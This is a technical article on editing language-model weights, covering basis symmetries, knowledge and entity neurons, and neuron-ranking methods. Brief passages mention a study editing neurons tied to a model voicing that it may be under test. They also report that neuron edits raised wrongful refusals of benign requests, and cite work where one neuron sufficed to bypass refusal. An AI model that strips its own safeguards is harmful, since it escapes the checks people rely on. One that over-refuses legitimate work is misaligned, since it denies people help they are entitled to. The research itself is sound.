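# Editing the weights of language models, and the coordinates in which an edit is local

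## Weight edits, bases and three meanings of "local"

Model editing changes what a trained language model does by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its predictions go out of date. Burundi moved its political capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019, so a model trained on older text will complete "The capital of Burundi is" with the wrong city. Retraining a large model to correct one answer is far too expensive. An editor therefore tries to change that answer and whatever follows from it without changing the rest of what the model has learned, such as the capital of Rwanda, French grammar, and the fact that Bujumbura is still Burundi's largest city.

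A weight edit replaces a weight matrix W of the trained model, once, with W + D, where D is small in some stated sense. Fine-tuning and external-memory editors can also produce a new answer. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on examples of the new behaviour, and the training procedure determines which weights change. External-memory editors leave the original weights unchanged and store corrections separately, and the system looks up a correction when a prompt seems to concern it.

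Most of the difficulty is in defining "small". A change can be small in one set of coordinates and large in another, and a small change to the weights can greatly affect what the model does.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer carries a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back. Attention moves information between tokens by giving each token a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and those before it. The MLP block processes each token separately, and most editing methods modify this block. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

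A plain MLP block consists of an input matrix, a nonlinearity and an output matrix:

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x)

In the 12-layer models that Oskin (2026) trained from scratch in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, x has 768 entries, and W_in turns them into 3,072 numbers, one for each hidden unit, or neuron. The function σ then acts on each number separately. It may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Row j of W_in determines how neuron j's activation, a_j, depends on the stream. The neuron contributes column j of W_out, multiplied by a_j, and the block's output is the sum of these contributions.

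Many newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated form with two input matrices:

F(x) = W_down [σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The nonlinearity acts only on the gate branch, and the other branch stays linear until the multiplication. This difference affects which neuron-level measurements are meaningful.

Before each block, a normalisation step rescales the stream. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. The older LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean of the coordinates.

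### Rank, bases and features

The rank of a matrix D is the number of independent directions in which its output can point. A rank-one edit is the smallest kind by this measure. It has the form D = uvᵀ, and its effect on an input x is easy to read off:

(W + D)x = Wx + (v·x)u

The vector v determines which inputs trigger the edit, and u determines what the edit adds. If W is a 768 by 3,072 output matrix, D may change all 2.4 million of its entries, although the 3,840 numbers in u and v specify D completely. The ROME method, which uses rank-one edits to change stored facts, chooses u and v from the model's activations.

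A basis is a set of directions that serve as coordinates for a vector space. The numbers a computer stores for an activation are its coordinates in one particular basis, and they need not mean anything individually. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard argument, using word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and apply M⁻¹ to the weights that come next, the model computes exactly what it did before, even though the embeddings' coordinates have changed. The paper calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture rules out such arbitrary changes of basis, usually a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. By that standard, the hidden layer of an MLP has a privileged basis, but the residual stream does not. A privileged basis makes features more likely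 to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will.

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the model represents. The usual working hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. They trained a model to pass five features through two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the model kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about how far their result applies to large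 language models.

A two-dimensional example shows why the basis matters to an editor. Suppose the model represents one feature along f = (1, 1)/√2 and another along g = (1, −1)/√2, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose also that the activation equals f, so its stored coordinates are (0.71, 0.71), and that the editor wants to delete f.

Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 0.71), whose component along f is 0.5 and whose component along g is −0.5. Half of the target remains, and the edit has introduced a negative amount of an unrelated feature. Projecting out f, which means replacing x with x − (f·x)f, removes f entirely and leaves g at zero. The difference is larger for an activation of f + 2g. Projection leaves 2g, as it should, while zeroing the coordinate changes the f component from 1 to −0.5 and the g component from 2 to 0.5.

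Both operations are rank-one weight edits. If a matrix W produces the activation, zeroing the first coordinate adds −e₁e₁ᵀW to W, where e₁ = (1, 0), and projecting out f adds −ffᵀW. Zeroing the coordinate changes one row of W and projecting out f changes both, so if we chose the edit that altered fewer weights, we would choose the worse one.

Choosing the right direction does not help if features overlap. Projecting out one corner of the pentagon leaves the two nearest features with about 90% of their strength along their own directions, and the two on the far side with about 35%. No choice of basis fixes this, because a rotation does not change the angles between features.

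### Three meanings of "local"

Papers on model editing use "local" for at least three things.

"Local" can mean that few weights change. One can count the altered entries, take the rank of D, or measure D's size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. These measures depend only on the edit, so one can compute them without running the model.

"Local" can mean that an edit changes few outputs. For example, the model answers the Burundi question differently and everything else as before. Many papers measure this property and call it "locality", but "specificity" is less confusing.

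"Local" can also mean that the computation happens in one place, for instance that a few neurons in one layer link Burundi to its capital. This is a claim about the unedited model.

None of the three meanings implies another. Rotating the whole residual stream, as described below, changes nearly every weight in the model but none of its outputs. Changing a single gain in the final normalisation changes only one number but can, in principle, change every prediction. As for the computation, erasing the embedding of the token "Burundi" would ruin the model's answers about the country, but that would not show that the model stores its facts about Burundi there.

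Researchers usually score an edit on three quantities. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the prompt that defined the edit. In some papers the new answer must be the most probable one, while in others it only has to be more probable than the old one, which is much easier. The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to rewordings of the prompt, such as "Burundi's government has its seat in the city of". Specificity is the share of prompts about other facts on which the answer stays the same. These facts are often similar to the edited one, such as the capital of Rwanda.

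These scores measure only a sample of the model's outputs. A model could score perfectly on all three and still name Bujumbura when asked for the capital of the country that contains Bujumbura. The scores also don't show where the model had stored the fact.

### The four premises of a targeted edit

The case for targeted editing rests on a chain of four premises.

1. The behaviour depends on a small part of the model's computation.
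2. That part is small in the coordinates that the edit uses.
3. Other behaviours do not share those coordinates.
4. Changing that part alters everything that should follow from the change, and nothing else.

An edit can fail to be local in any of these three senses, and the remedies differ. If a behaviour really does depend on computation throughout the network, no choice of coordinates will make a small edit sufficient. If it depends on one direction but the editor works with single coordinates, the part to be edited looks larger than it is. A typical direction in 768 dimensions has about 0.036 of its length on each axis, so nearly all the coordinates seem involved, but none seems important. A better basis fixes that problem, but it doesn't help when features overlap, because other behaviours also depend on the direction being edited.

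The last premise concerns both meaning and mechanism. The way the world works determines which other facts should change when a country's capital changes, but a model may store those facts as separate associations that have to be edited one by one. Specificity tests part of this premise by sampling facts that should stay fixed. The paraphrase score samples what should change, but it covers only rewordings of the edited fact.

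### Which changes of coordinates leave the model intact

Whether a part of a model is small can depend on the coordinates the edit uses, because a model has many possible sets of coordinates. The residual stream allows the most freedom in choosing them.

An orthogonal matrix Q rotates or reflects vectors, preserving their lengths and angles. If the stream x is replaced with Qx everywhere, each matrix that reads the stream must be multiplied by the inverse of Q, so W_in becomes W_inQᵀ, and each matrix that writes to it must be multiplied by Q, so W_out becomes QW_out. The hidden layer then receives W_inQᵀQx = W_inx, as before, and the block's output is multiplied by Q, like the stream it is added to. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same Q, because they all add to or read from a single stream.

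RMSNorm's gains complicate this. Dividing a vector by its length commutes with rotation, but the gains scale each coordinate separately, which ties the model to its stored axes. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) proves that if every two coordinates differ in at least one gain, the only orthogonal changes of basis that leave the gains acting on each coordinate separately are reorderings and sign flips. In five public models, he found no two coordinates with the same gains throughout.

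This restriction can be removed, however, without changing the function the model computes. Once the gains are multiplied into the matrix that reads the normalised stream, they can all be set to one, and any rotation is then allowed. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this step to rotate large models before storing their weights and activations at four-bit precision.

LayerNorm is harder to combine with rotations because it subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction whose entries are all equal. In *KroQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing image generators, rotating before the normalisation and rotating back afterwards changed the output of RMSNorm by at most 0.0000017 and that of LayerNorm by as much as 0.92. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this problem by moving the centring into the neighbouring matrices, which gives an equivalent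 model with RMSNorm.

The hidden units of an MLP allow far fewer changes of basis. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so mixing two units before it and unmixing them afterwards gives a different function. Reordering the units leaves the function unchanged if the rows of the input matrix and the columns of the output matrix are reordered in the same way. Whether units can be rescaled depends on the architecture. With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's input row by any positive number and divide its output column by the same number. This fails with GELU because its output does not scale in proportion to its input, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes. In a gated MLP, the rescaling works on the linear branch, where the number can also be negative.

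| Part of the model | Changes that keep the function |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with gains multiplied into the next matrix | Any rotation or reflection |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm with separate gains | Reordering coordinates, flipping their signs |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm as stored | Reordering coordinates, flipping all signs at once |
| MLP hidden units, GELU | Reordering |
| MLP hidden units, ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling |
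| MLP hidden units, gated | Reordering, rescaling the linear branch by any nonzero number |

Coordinate changes in the residual stream and in the hidden units are independent of each other. Sweeney shows that changing the residual coordinates leaves every hidden activation numerically identical. A neuron therefore fires on the same inputs in any residual basis, although the vector it writes has different coordinates.

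Experiments on image classifiers confirm that the axes of hidden layers matter in a network with nonlinearities. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) applied a random rotation just before a layer's nonlinearity in a convolutional network with 92% accuracy. They then froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, but this did not restore the original accuracy. When they repeated this layer after layer, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained.

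There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two networks agree up to a linear map and a shift on each of two adjacent layers, then the units that the task uses must match one to one. The theorem covers networks with ReLU, where the units match up to rescaling, and networks with one smooth nonlinearity. The match covers the whole layer only for networks with no units to spare on a hard task, and a large language model may not be such a network.

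Even a privileged basis can differ between training runs. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starts and found that, under the best one-to-one matching of neurons, correlations were well short of perfect and hardly improved as the networks grew wider. Researchers disagree about whether single neurons are still a model's natural units.

### The coordinate-change test

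These symmetries give a test for any editing method. The test applies the same editing rule, with the same request, to a trained model and to a copy that computes the same function in different coordinates. If the two edited models still compute the same function as each other, the rule passes for that change of coordinates. If they don't, the result of the edit depended on how the model's weights are written down, not only on the function the model computes.

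The effect of the rule "set the first residual coordinate to zero" depends on the choice of coordinates. In the two-dimensional example, it is a poor edit in the original coordinates but becomes the perfect edit after a 45-degree rotation puts f on the first axis. Sweeney proves more generally that the only orthogonal changes of coordinates that turn every edit of this kind into another of the same kind are those that reorder the coordinates, flip their signs, or both.

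Projecting out a direction doesn't depend on the choice of basis, as long as the editor computes the direction from the model's own activations, for example as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. Rotating the model also rotates that difference, so the edit removes the same thing.

Rotating the residual stream does not mix the neurons of a gated MLP, but rescaling the neurons can change which ones an edit selects. For example, a rule might rank neurons by the length of their output columns and edit the top ten. Multiplying any neuron's output column by a large enough number and dividing the matching row of W_up by the same number moves that neuron to the top of the ranking without changing the MLP's output. A rule that ranks neurons by activation times output column is unaffected by this rescaling, because the two factors cancel.

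In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tested a popular way of deciding which parts of a model matter, which is to rank them by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. Each of the parallel heads in an attention block has a query matrix and a key matrix that affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one matrix by c and dividing the other by c therefore leaves the model's output unchanged, but it rescales their gradients in opposite directions. Across 66 comparisons on text classifiers, the top three heads before and after such a change typically had one head in common.

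In the most extreme of 14 pruning experiments, the two rankings differed on only four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model classified sentence sentiment with 94.84% accuracy and the other with 50.92%, which is about chance. Kim also proves that suitable rescalings can produce any ranking, as long as the gradients are not zero, and the proof covers the neurons of gated MLPs. The problem may be milder in practice, since eight public models needed corrections of at most about 16% to balance their paired matrices. But the rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings Kim tried.

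The test separates claims about a model's function from claims about its coordinates, and claims about coordinates need evidence that training has made the axes special. A rule that fails may still work well on the model as it stands. Training might reliably leave meaningful features on the stored axes, and a rule that reads those axes would then work because of training. Passing doesn't show that a rule is good, since a rule can consistently remove the wrong direction.

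### Do separately trained models share a residual basis?

Evidence from small models suggests that training does not always put the same features on the same residual axes, so the freedom to rotate matters in practice. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine public copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, each trained from a different random start. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on one copy's activations and then applied it to the other copies. From the third layer on, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than simply guessing the average activation every time.

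He then used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between each pair of copies. With that correction, the same autoencoder recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with 32.00 for random rotations in 512 dimensions, and their eigenvalues followed the same distribution as those of random rotations. Reordering the coordinates did not account for them.

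The claim that the copies use different bases seems well supported, but some of McCann's own figures weaken the claim that they differ only by a rotation. On his smaller toy model, an autoencoder scored 94% to 98% at reconstructing random noise with the right mean and covariance, so a high score after rotation may show little more than that the covariances now match. A stricter measure is whether each dictionary feature fires on the same tokens in both copies. The average correlation rose after rotation from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is a real gain but leaves much unexplained.

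Dictionaries trained on different copies unexpectedly contained closely matching directions before any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9. If a random rotation separated the copies, the best matches should have been around 0.2. McCann attributes this to a difference between the half of the autoencoder that reads activations and the half that writes them, but both halves work in the same coordinates. Starting the dictionaries' training from the same random numbers could produce such a match whatever the models had learned.

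Oskin reaches a compatible conclusion by a different method. He aligned two 12-layer models, trained from different seeds, by the directions in which they read out their answers. After alignment, their internal directions for the same concepts were about 90 degrees apart, as expected for unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space. He also chose a random basis before training and added a penalty to make the middle layers use it. The layers adopted that basis with no loss of quality.

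A rotation alone poorly describes how larger models differ. Sweeney compared Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which come from separate training runs on different data. On held-out text, the best reordering of the axes with sign flips predicted one model's activations from the other's worse than a constant would, so the axes do not correspond. A rotation explained 15% of the variance, and an unrestricted linear map explained 47%.

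In the mathematics-trained descendant of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 96% of the residual coordinates still matched their positions in the parent, and in several other pairs of related models, 100% did. Edit vectors computed in a base model may therefore also work in a fine-tuned version of it, but McCann warns that vectors from methods like ROME would need to be rotated before being transferred between separately trained models.

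### Why Adam can still favour some axes

A rotation that leaves a network's function unchanged can still change the result of training. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a thought experiment: rotate a network's parameters, train it, then undo the rotation. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation. Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, gives a different one, because it divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. The estimate uses squares taken entry by entry, and this squaring does not commute with rotation.

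The first sign that this matters in practice was a handful of residual coordinates with very large values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found between 20 and 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. If the axes were arbitrary, the coordinates of an activation should look normally distributed, but these had far heavier tails. They then tested possible explanations. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove the outliers. Rotating a trained model with this change barely affected its loss, so rounding errors in its forward pass were not the cause.

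Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When all blocks shared one rotation, the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates in which the blocks computed and vanished from those of the stream. When each block had its own rotation, the tails nearly disappeared everywhere, and the models performed just as well. They named the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause but did not claim to have proved it. *S2D* (2026) summarises later work which found that models trained with plain gradient descent develop much weaker outliers, and that training in a rotated basis removes the outliers without reducing performance.

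Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, isolated the effect in a small transformer that learns addition modulo 47. He trained pairs of models that started as the same function, but in one model of each pair he had rotated each head's query and key matrices together, which leaves their product unchanged. Under gradient descent, the two models remained equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, by ten thousand times more than a tiny random disturbance would explain, and by the end their query-key products were 56% apart.

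This matters for editing in two ways. First, a favoured axis is a reason to expect some structure in the stored coordinates, but a large value on an axis isn't evidence that the axis represents one thing, and a few dozen outliers leave more than a thousand coordinates unexplained. Second, fine-tuning, which many papers use as the baseline for weight edits, also depends on the choice of coordinates. With gradient descent, it passes the coordinate-change test for rotations but fails for rescalings, because rescaling a weight also rescales its update. With Adam, it fails for both. The practical effect may be slight when training is short. Singh found that twins fine-tuned from the public GPT-2 small weights could be averaged into one model with no loss, while twins trained from scratch with Adam could not.

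## Edits to single neurons

The smallest weight edits change w_j, the output column of a single MLP neuron j. An editor can set the column to zero, which removes the neuron, or multiply it by a number, which strengthens, weakens or reverses the neuron's effect. The editor can also add a new vector u to the column, so the neuron also writes u whenever it fires.

Each of these edits has rank one, because adding u to column j of the output matrix means adding u e_jᵀ to the matrix, where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A rank-one edit can use any direction in the hidden layer as its trigger, but a neuron edit has to use one of the layer's axes.

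### Scoring and changing neurons

A neuron-level method first scores each neuron by how much it contributes to a behaviour. It then usually keeps only the neurons that score highly on several wordings of the same prompt, and changes their output columns.

The most direct score is the effect of ablation: switch one neuron off and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. This takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, so researchers often use something cheaper. Activation contrast compares a neuron's average activation on prompts that show the behaviour with its average on prompts that don't. It is quick, but a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the answer. Attribution uses gradients. The simplest version multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that activation, which estimates the effect of switching the neuron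 off. Integrated gradients, a more careful version, follows the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value, a_j:

score(j) = a_j ∫₀¹ P′(t a_j) dt

Here P(a) is the probability of the answer when neuron j has activation a, and P′ is its derivative. If only neuron j changes as its activation goes from 0 to a_j, the score is exactly P(a_j) − P(0), the drop in probability that ablating the neuron would cause.

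Switching a neuron off can mean fixing it at a value other than zero, since its usual activation may be well away from zero. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) edits neurons linked to a model writing that it may be under test, fixing each one at its average activation on other text, m_j. The equivalent weight edit zeroes the neuron's column w_j and adds the constant vector m_j w_j to the block's output. The control edits used the same number of random neurons from the same layers.

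### What the coordinate-change test requires

Zeroing a neuron's column or multiplying it by a constant passes the coordinate-change test for every change of basis that the hidden layer allows, and so does scoring neurons by activation times gradient. In a gated MLP, however, two common steps fail the test. Ranking neurons by raw activation fails because rescaling can change the activations arbitrarily. Adding a fixed vector u to a column fails because the same u has half the effect if a rescaling has halved the neuron's activations.

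Passing the test only makes "neuron j" a well-defined thing to remove. The edit works only if the behaviour also depends on a few individual axes, which is the second premise of targeted editing in its strongest form. If the behaviour depends instead on a direction spread evenly over 400 hidden units, zeroing five of them removes just over 1% of that direction, while a rank-one edit can delete it completely.

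### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, introduced this kind of editing for facts. They used BERT, an older model that fills in blanks and has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. For a fact such as Ireland's capital, they gave the model about nine differently worded sentences with the answer blanked out, and scored the neurons at the blank by integrated gradients. They selected the neurons with at least a fifth of the top score for each wording, then kept those that appeared in about 70% of the wordings, expecting neurons that respond to grammar or vocabulary to drop out when the wording changed.

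This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. They had adjusted the 70% threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the number isn't evidence that a fact occupies four neurons. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, leaving most of it in place, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen by activation alone lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so the choice of neurons matters. But the test is not fully independent of how the neurons were chosen. The score picks out neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the answer, so removing them was more or less bound to lower it.

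To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word embedding from the output columns of about four neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. Random neurons are a weak control because most are probably inactive on the prompt, so rewriting their columns would do little. Neurons that fire just as strongly on the same prompt would have been a better comparison.

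The edit also writes something new into a column, so its success shows that the neuron fires at the right moment, not that it held the old answer. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) supports this reading. It attached one new neuron to each of three language models and trained only that neuron's weights on the new text. Accuracy was close to 100%, even though the neuron had not existed when the models learned their facts.

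Dai and colleagues had more success erasing whole relations. They zeroed the columns of the 20 neurons that came up most often among facts of one relation and measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Erasing places of birth roughly doubled perplexity on that relation and raised it by 1.1% on other relations. Erasing places of work raised it by 141% on that relation and by 10% on others.

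### The same search applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on the English grammar rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural words and another for the singular ones. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "two" and "several" less likely, although neither word was used in the search, and made most singular words more likely.

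This is good evidence for a neuron that tracks grammatical number. It also counts against the idea that the method finds stores of factual knowledge, because the method gave similar results for grammar, with about as few neurons and in the same upper layers. Niu and colleagues also found that zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely. That word can precede a singular noun but more often precedes a plural one, so they concluded that the neuron reflects patterns of word use rather than the grammatical rule. But zeroing a neuron for plural meaning might have the same effect.

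Their stronger objection is that the edits rarely change the answer. Zeroing the number neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also proposed two harder tests. The symmetry test checks whether a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada also gives Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. The synonymy test checks whether an edit about who treats a toothache carries over to "tooth pain". They ran both tests on ROME but not on neuron edits, so their case against neuron edits relies on the low success rates.

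### Neurons for people and places

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to an entity, such as a person or a city, rather than to one fact about it. They recorded activations at the last token of the name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They standardised each neuron's activation against generic prompts to get z, and ranked the neurons by

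S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

This score is high for neurons that respond to the name both strongly and consistently, and it does not change when a neuron is rescaled. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top-scoring neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the 200 entities tested. Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons near the top of BERT, but they looked at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, rather than at the name, so the two results don't conflict.

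Yona and colleagues then multiplied the neuron's activation by factors as low as −3. They did this at every token, so scaling the neuron's output column would have had the same effect. With the Obama neuron at −3, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the entity's neuron substantially reduced recall about that entity without destabilising the model. They call this evidence that the neurons are necessary, which seems too strong. A factor of −3 makes a neuron add the opposite of its usual vector at triple strength, and deleting the neuron might reduce recall much less.

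The reverse experiment is more convincing. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the layer's activations at that position to an average over entities, and then set one neuron to a value derived from the real entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions included a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron. They tuned the strength separately for each entity, which inflates the result, but tuning can hardly explain a gap that large.

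The same neuron usually came up for misspellings of Obama's name and for "Paris" in other scripts. The instruction-tuned version of the model kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Other model families gave much weaker results:

| Model | Entities passing the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, entities passing the reverse test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
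| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

All 200 entities are popular, so the experiment provides little evidence about obscure people and places. Some related entities share a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Troy and Helen of Troy, so an edit to one would probably affect the other.

An editor can use an entity neuron to suppress everything the model knows about Obama at once, which is useful for removing knowledge but not for correcting a single fact. When Yona and colleagues tried to change one fact, the name of Obama's wife, they trained a vector spanning the whole activation at that layer instead of editing the neuron.

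### One neuron and repetition loops

Neuron edits can also target faults in behaviour. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes fall into repetition loops when writing long lists. In one case E2B, the smallest of the four models, listed the first 47 of the 88 constellations mostly correctly, then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

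They recorded one loop, scored neurons by activation times gradient, and tested the leading candidates on 128 complete answers. The unedited E2B looped in 13 of them. Zeroing the three layer-10 neurons that most promoted the loop reduced that number to four, and reversing the sign of the strongest one alone reduced it to zero.

They tentatively suggest that other neurons can keep the loop going when the top three are gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports a similar effect in other models. As the experimenters pushed one neuron further from its normal value, units that had been inactive or had opposed the behaviour began to contribute to it. Zeroing a neuron can therefore understate its role in the intact model.

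The one-neuron edit looked much worse on new random seeds and new prompts, which were mostly rewordings of the old ones. Loops fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers, because the edit fixed five and caused three new ones. The model also ended its answer naturally 81 times instead of 90. Also tripling the output of a neuron in layer 12 cut the loops to one, with the same loss of natural endings.

Lazaridis and colleagues compared the two-neuron version with five random edits of the same size in the same layers. With the model's reasoning mode off, their edit left no loops in 48 answers, while the random edits each left three to five. With reasoning on, the model looped once with their edit and never without it, and four of the five random edits did at least as well as theirs.

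The best result came from the next larger model, E4B. Zeroing three of its 430,080 neurons reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 new answers and beat all five random edits in both modes. In the 31-billion-parameter model, reducing loops from 13 to 3 required zeroing 1,062 neurons.

Even in E4B, the scores did not identify a stable set of loop neurons. When the researchers recorded several loops on the same prompt and ranked the neurons separately for each loop, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.06. They used the scores to generate candidates, then selected among them with tests on complete answers.

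### Comparing ways of choosing neurons

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking neurons. They use "neuron" to mean one output row of any weight matrix in an attention or MLP block, which is broader than an MLP hidden unit. Zeroing row j of W_gate or W_up silences hidden unit j, but zeroing a row of W_down stops the block from writing to one residual coordinate, an edit that fails the coordinate-change test.

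In their first test, they zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important and measured perplexity. They also checked how closely a ranking based on 8 text samples agreed with one based on 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 samples | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda (size of weights times size of inputs) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
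| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Combined ranking of the last two | 0.945 | 66 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. The two methods with the most repeatable rankings performed by far the worst, so a stable ranking is not evidence that a method has found the important units.

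For their second test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, they zeroed the 2% of rows that relevance propagation ranked highest. The model then refused 81% of hateful requests and 93% of requests about crime. When they instead zeroed random rows, with the same number in each layer, it refused 27% and 26%. The choice of rows clearly matters, but the comparison with random rows overstates how much the edit increased refusals of hateful requests. The edited model refused 54 points more of these than the model with random rows zeroed, but only about 32 points more than the unedited model, which already refused 49%.

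This edit changes about 27,000 rows, 2% of those in the model, and its effects spread beyond the behavior it targets. On a harder test of wrongly refused requests, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and accuracy on school arithmetic fell by 22 to 34 points. For medical and legal requests, the method had to zero about 10% of the rows, and arithmetic scores fell to zero.

The rows chosen by integrated gradients and relevance propagation also overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet editing either set produced refusals. Many sets of rows are evidently enough, so a successful edit doesn't show that refusal is located in the rows it changed. Removing refusal may take a much smaller change than adding it. Lazaridis and colleagues cite work by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi in which a single MLP neuron was enough to bypass refusal.

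The choice of unit can undermine a comparison. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks "neurons" by ablation and by how much their activation reveals about the type of prompt, and notes that the two rankings can disagree. These neurons are coordinates of an attention head's output. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates separately, so one can mix them in the value matrix and undo the mixing in the output matrix without changing what the model computes. Both rankings therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

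### Where a few neurons are enough

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives the clearest case of a behaviour that depends on a few hidden axes, in a transformer trained on number puzzles. One experiment used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. When the neurons associated with the cell the model was about to fill were fixed at their average activation, the probability of the correct digit fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell's digit rose slightly. The other cell is a good control because filling it is the same kind of move on the same board.

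A puzzle has a limited set of moves, so a network can have separate neurons for each one. There are far more facts. Dai and colleagues studied 27,738 of them, and giving each fact four neurons of its own would take about three times as many neurons as BERT has. Facts must therefore share neurons or depend on patterns across many of them, and either way, edits to single neurons are less precise.

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to fall in between. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ablated the neurons that carried each of 16 concepts and compared the damage with that from ablating 320 random sets of the same size. Ablating a concept's neurons did more damage than ablating any of the random sets for two of the concepts early in training and for eight by the end.

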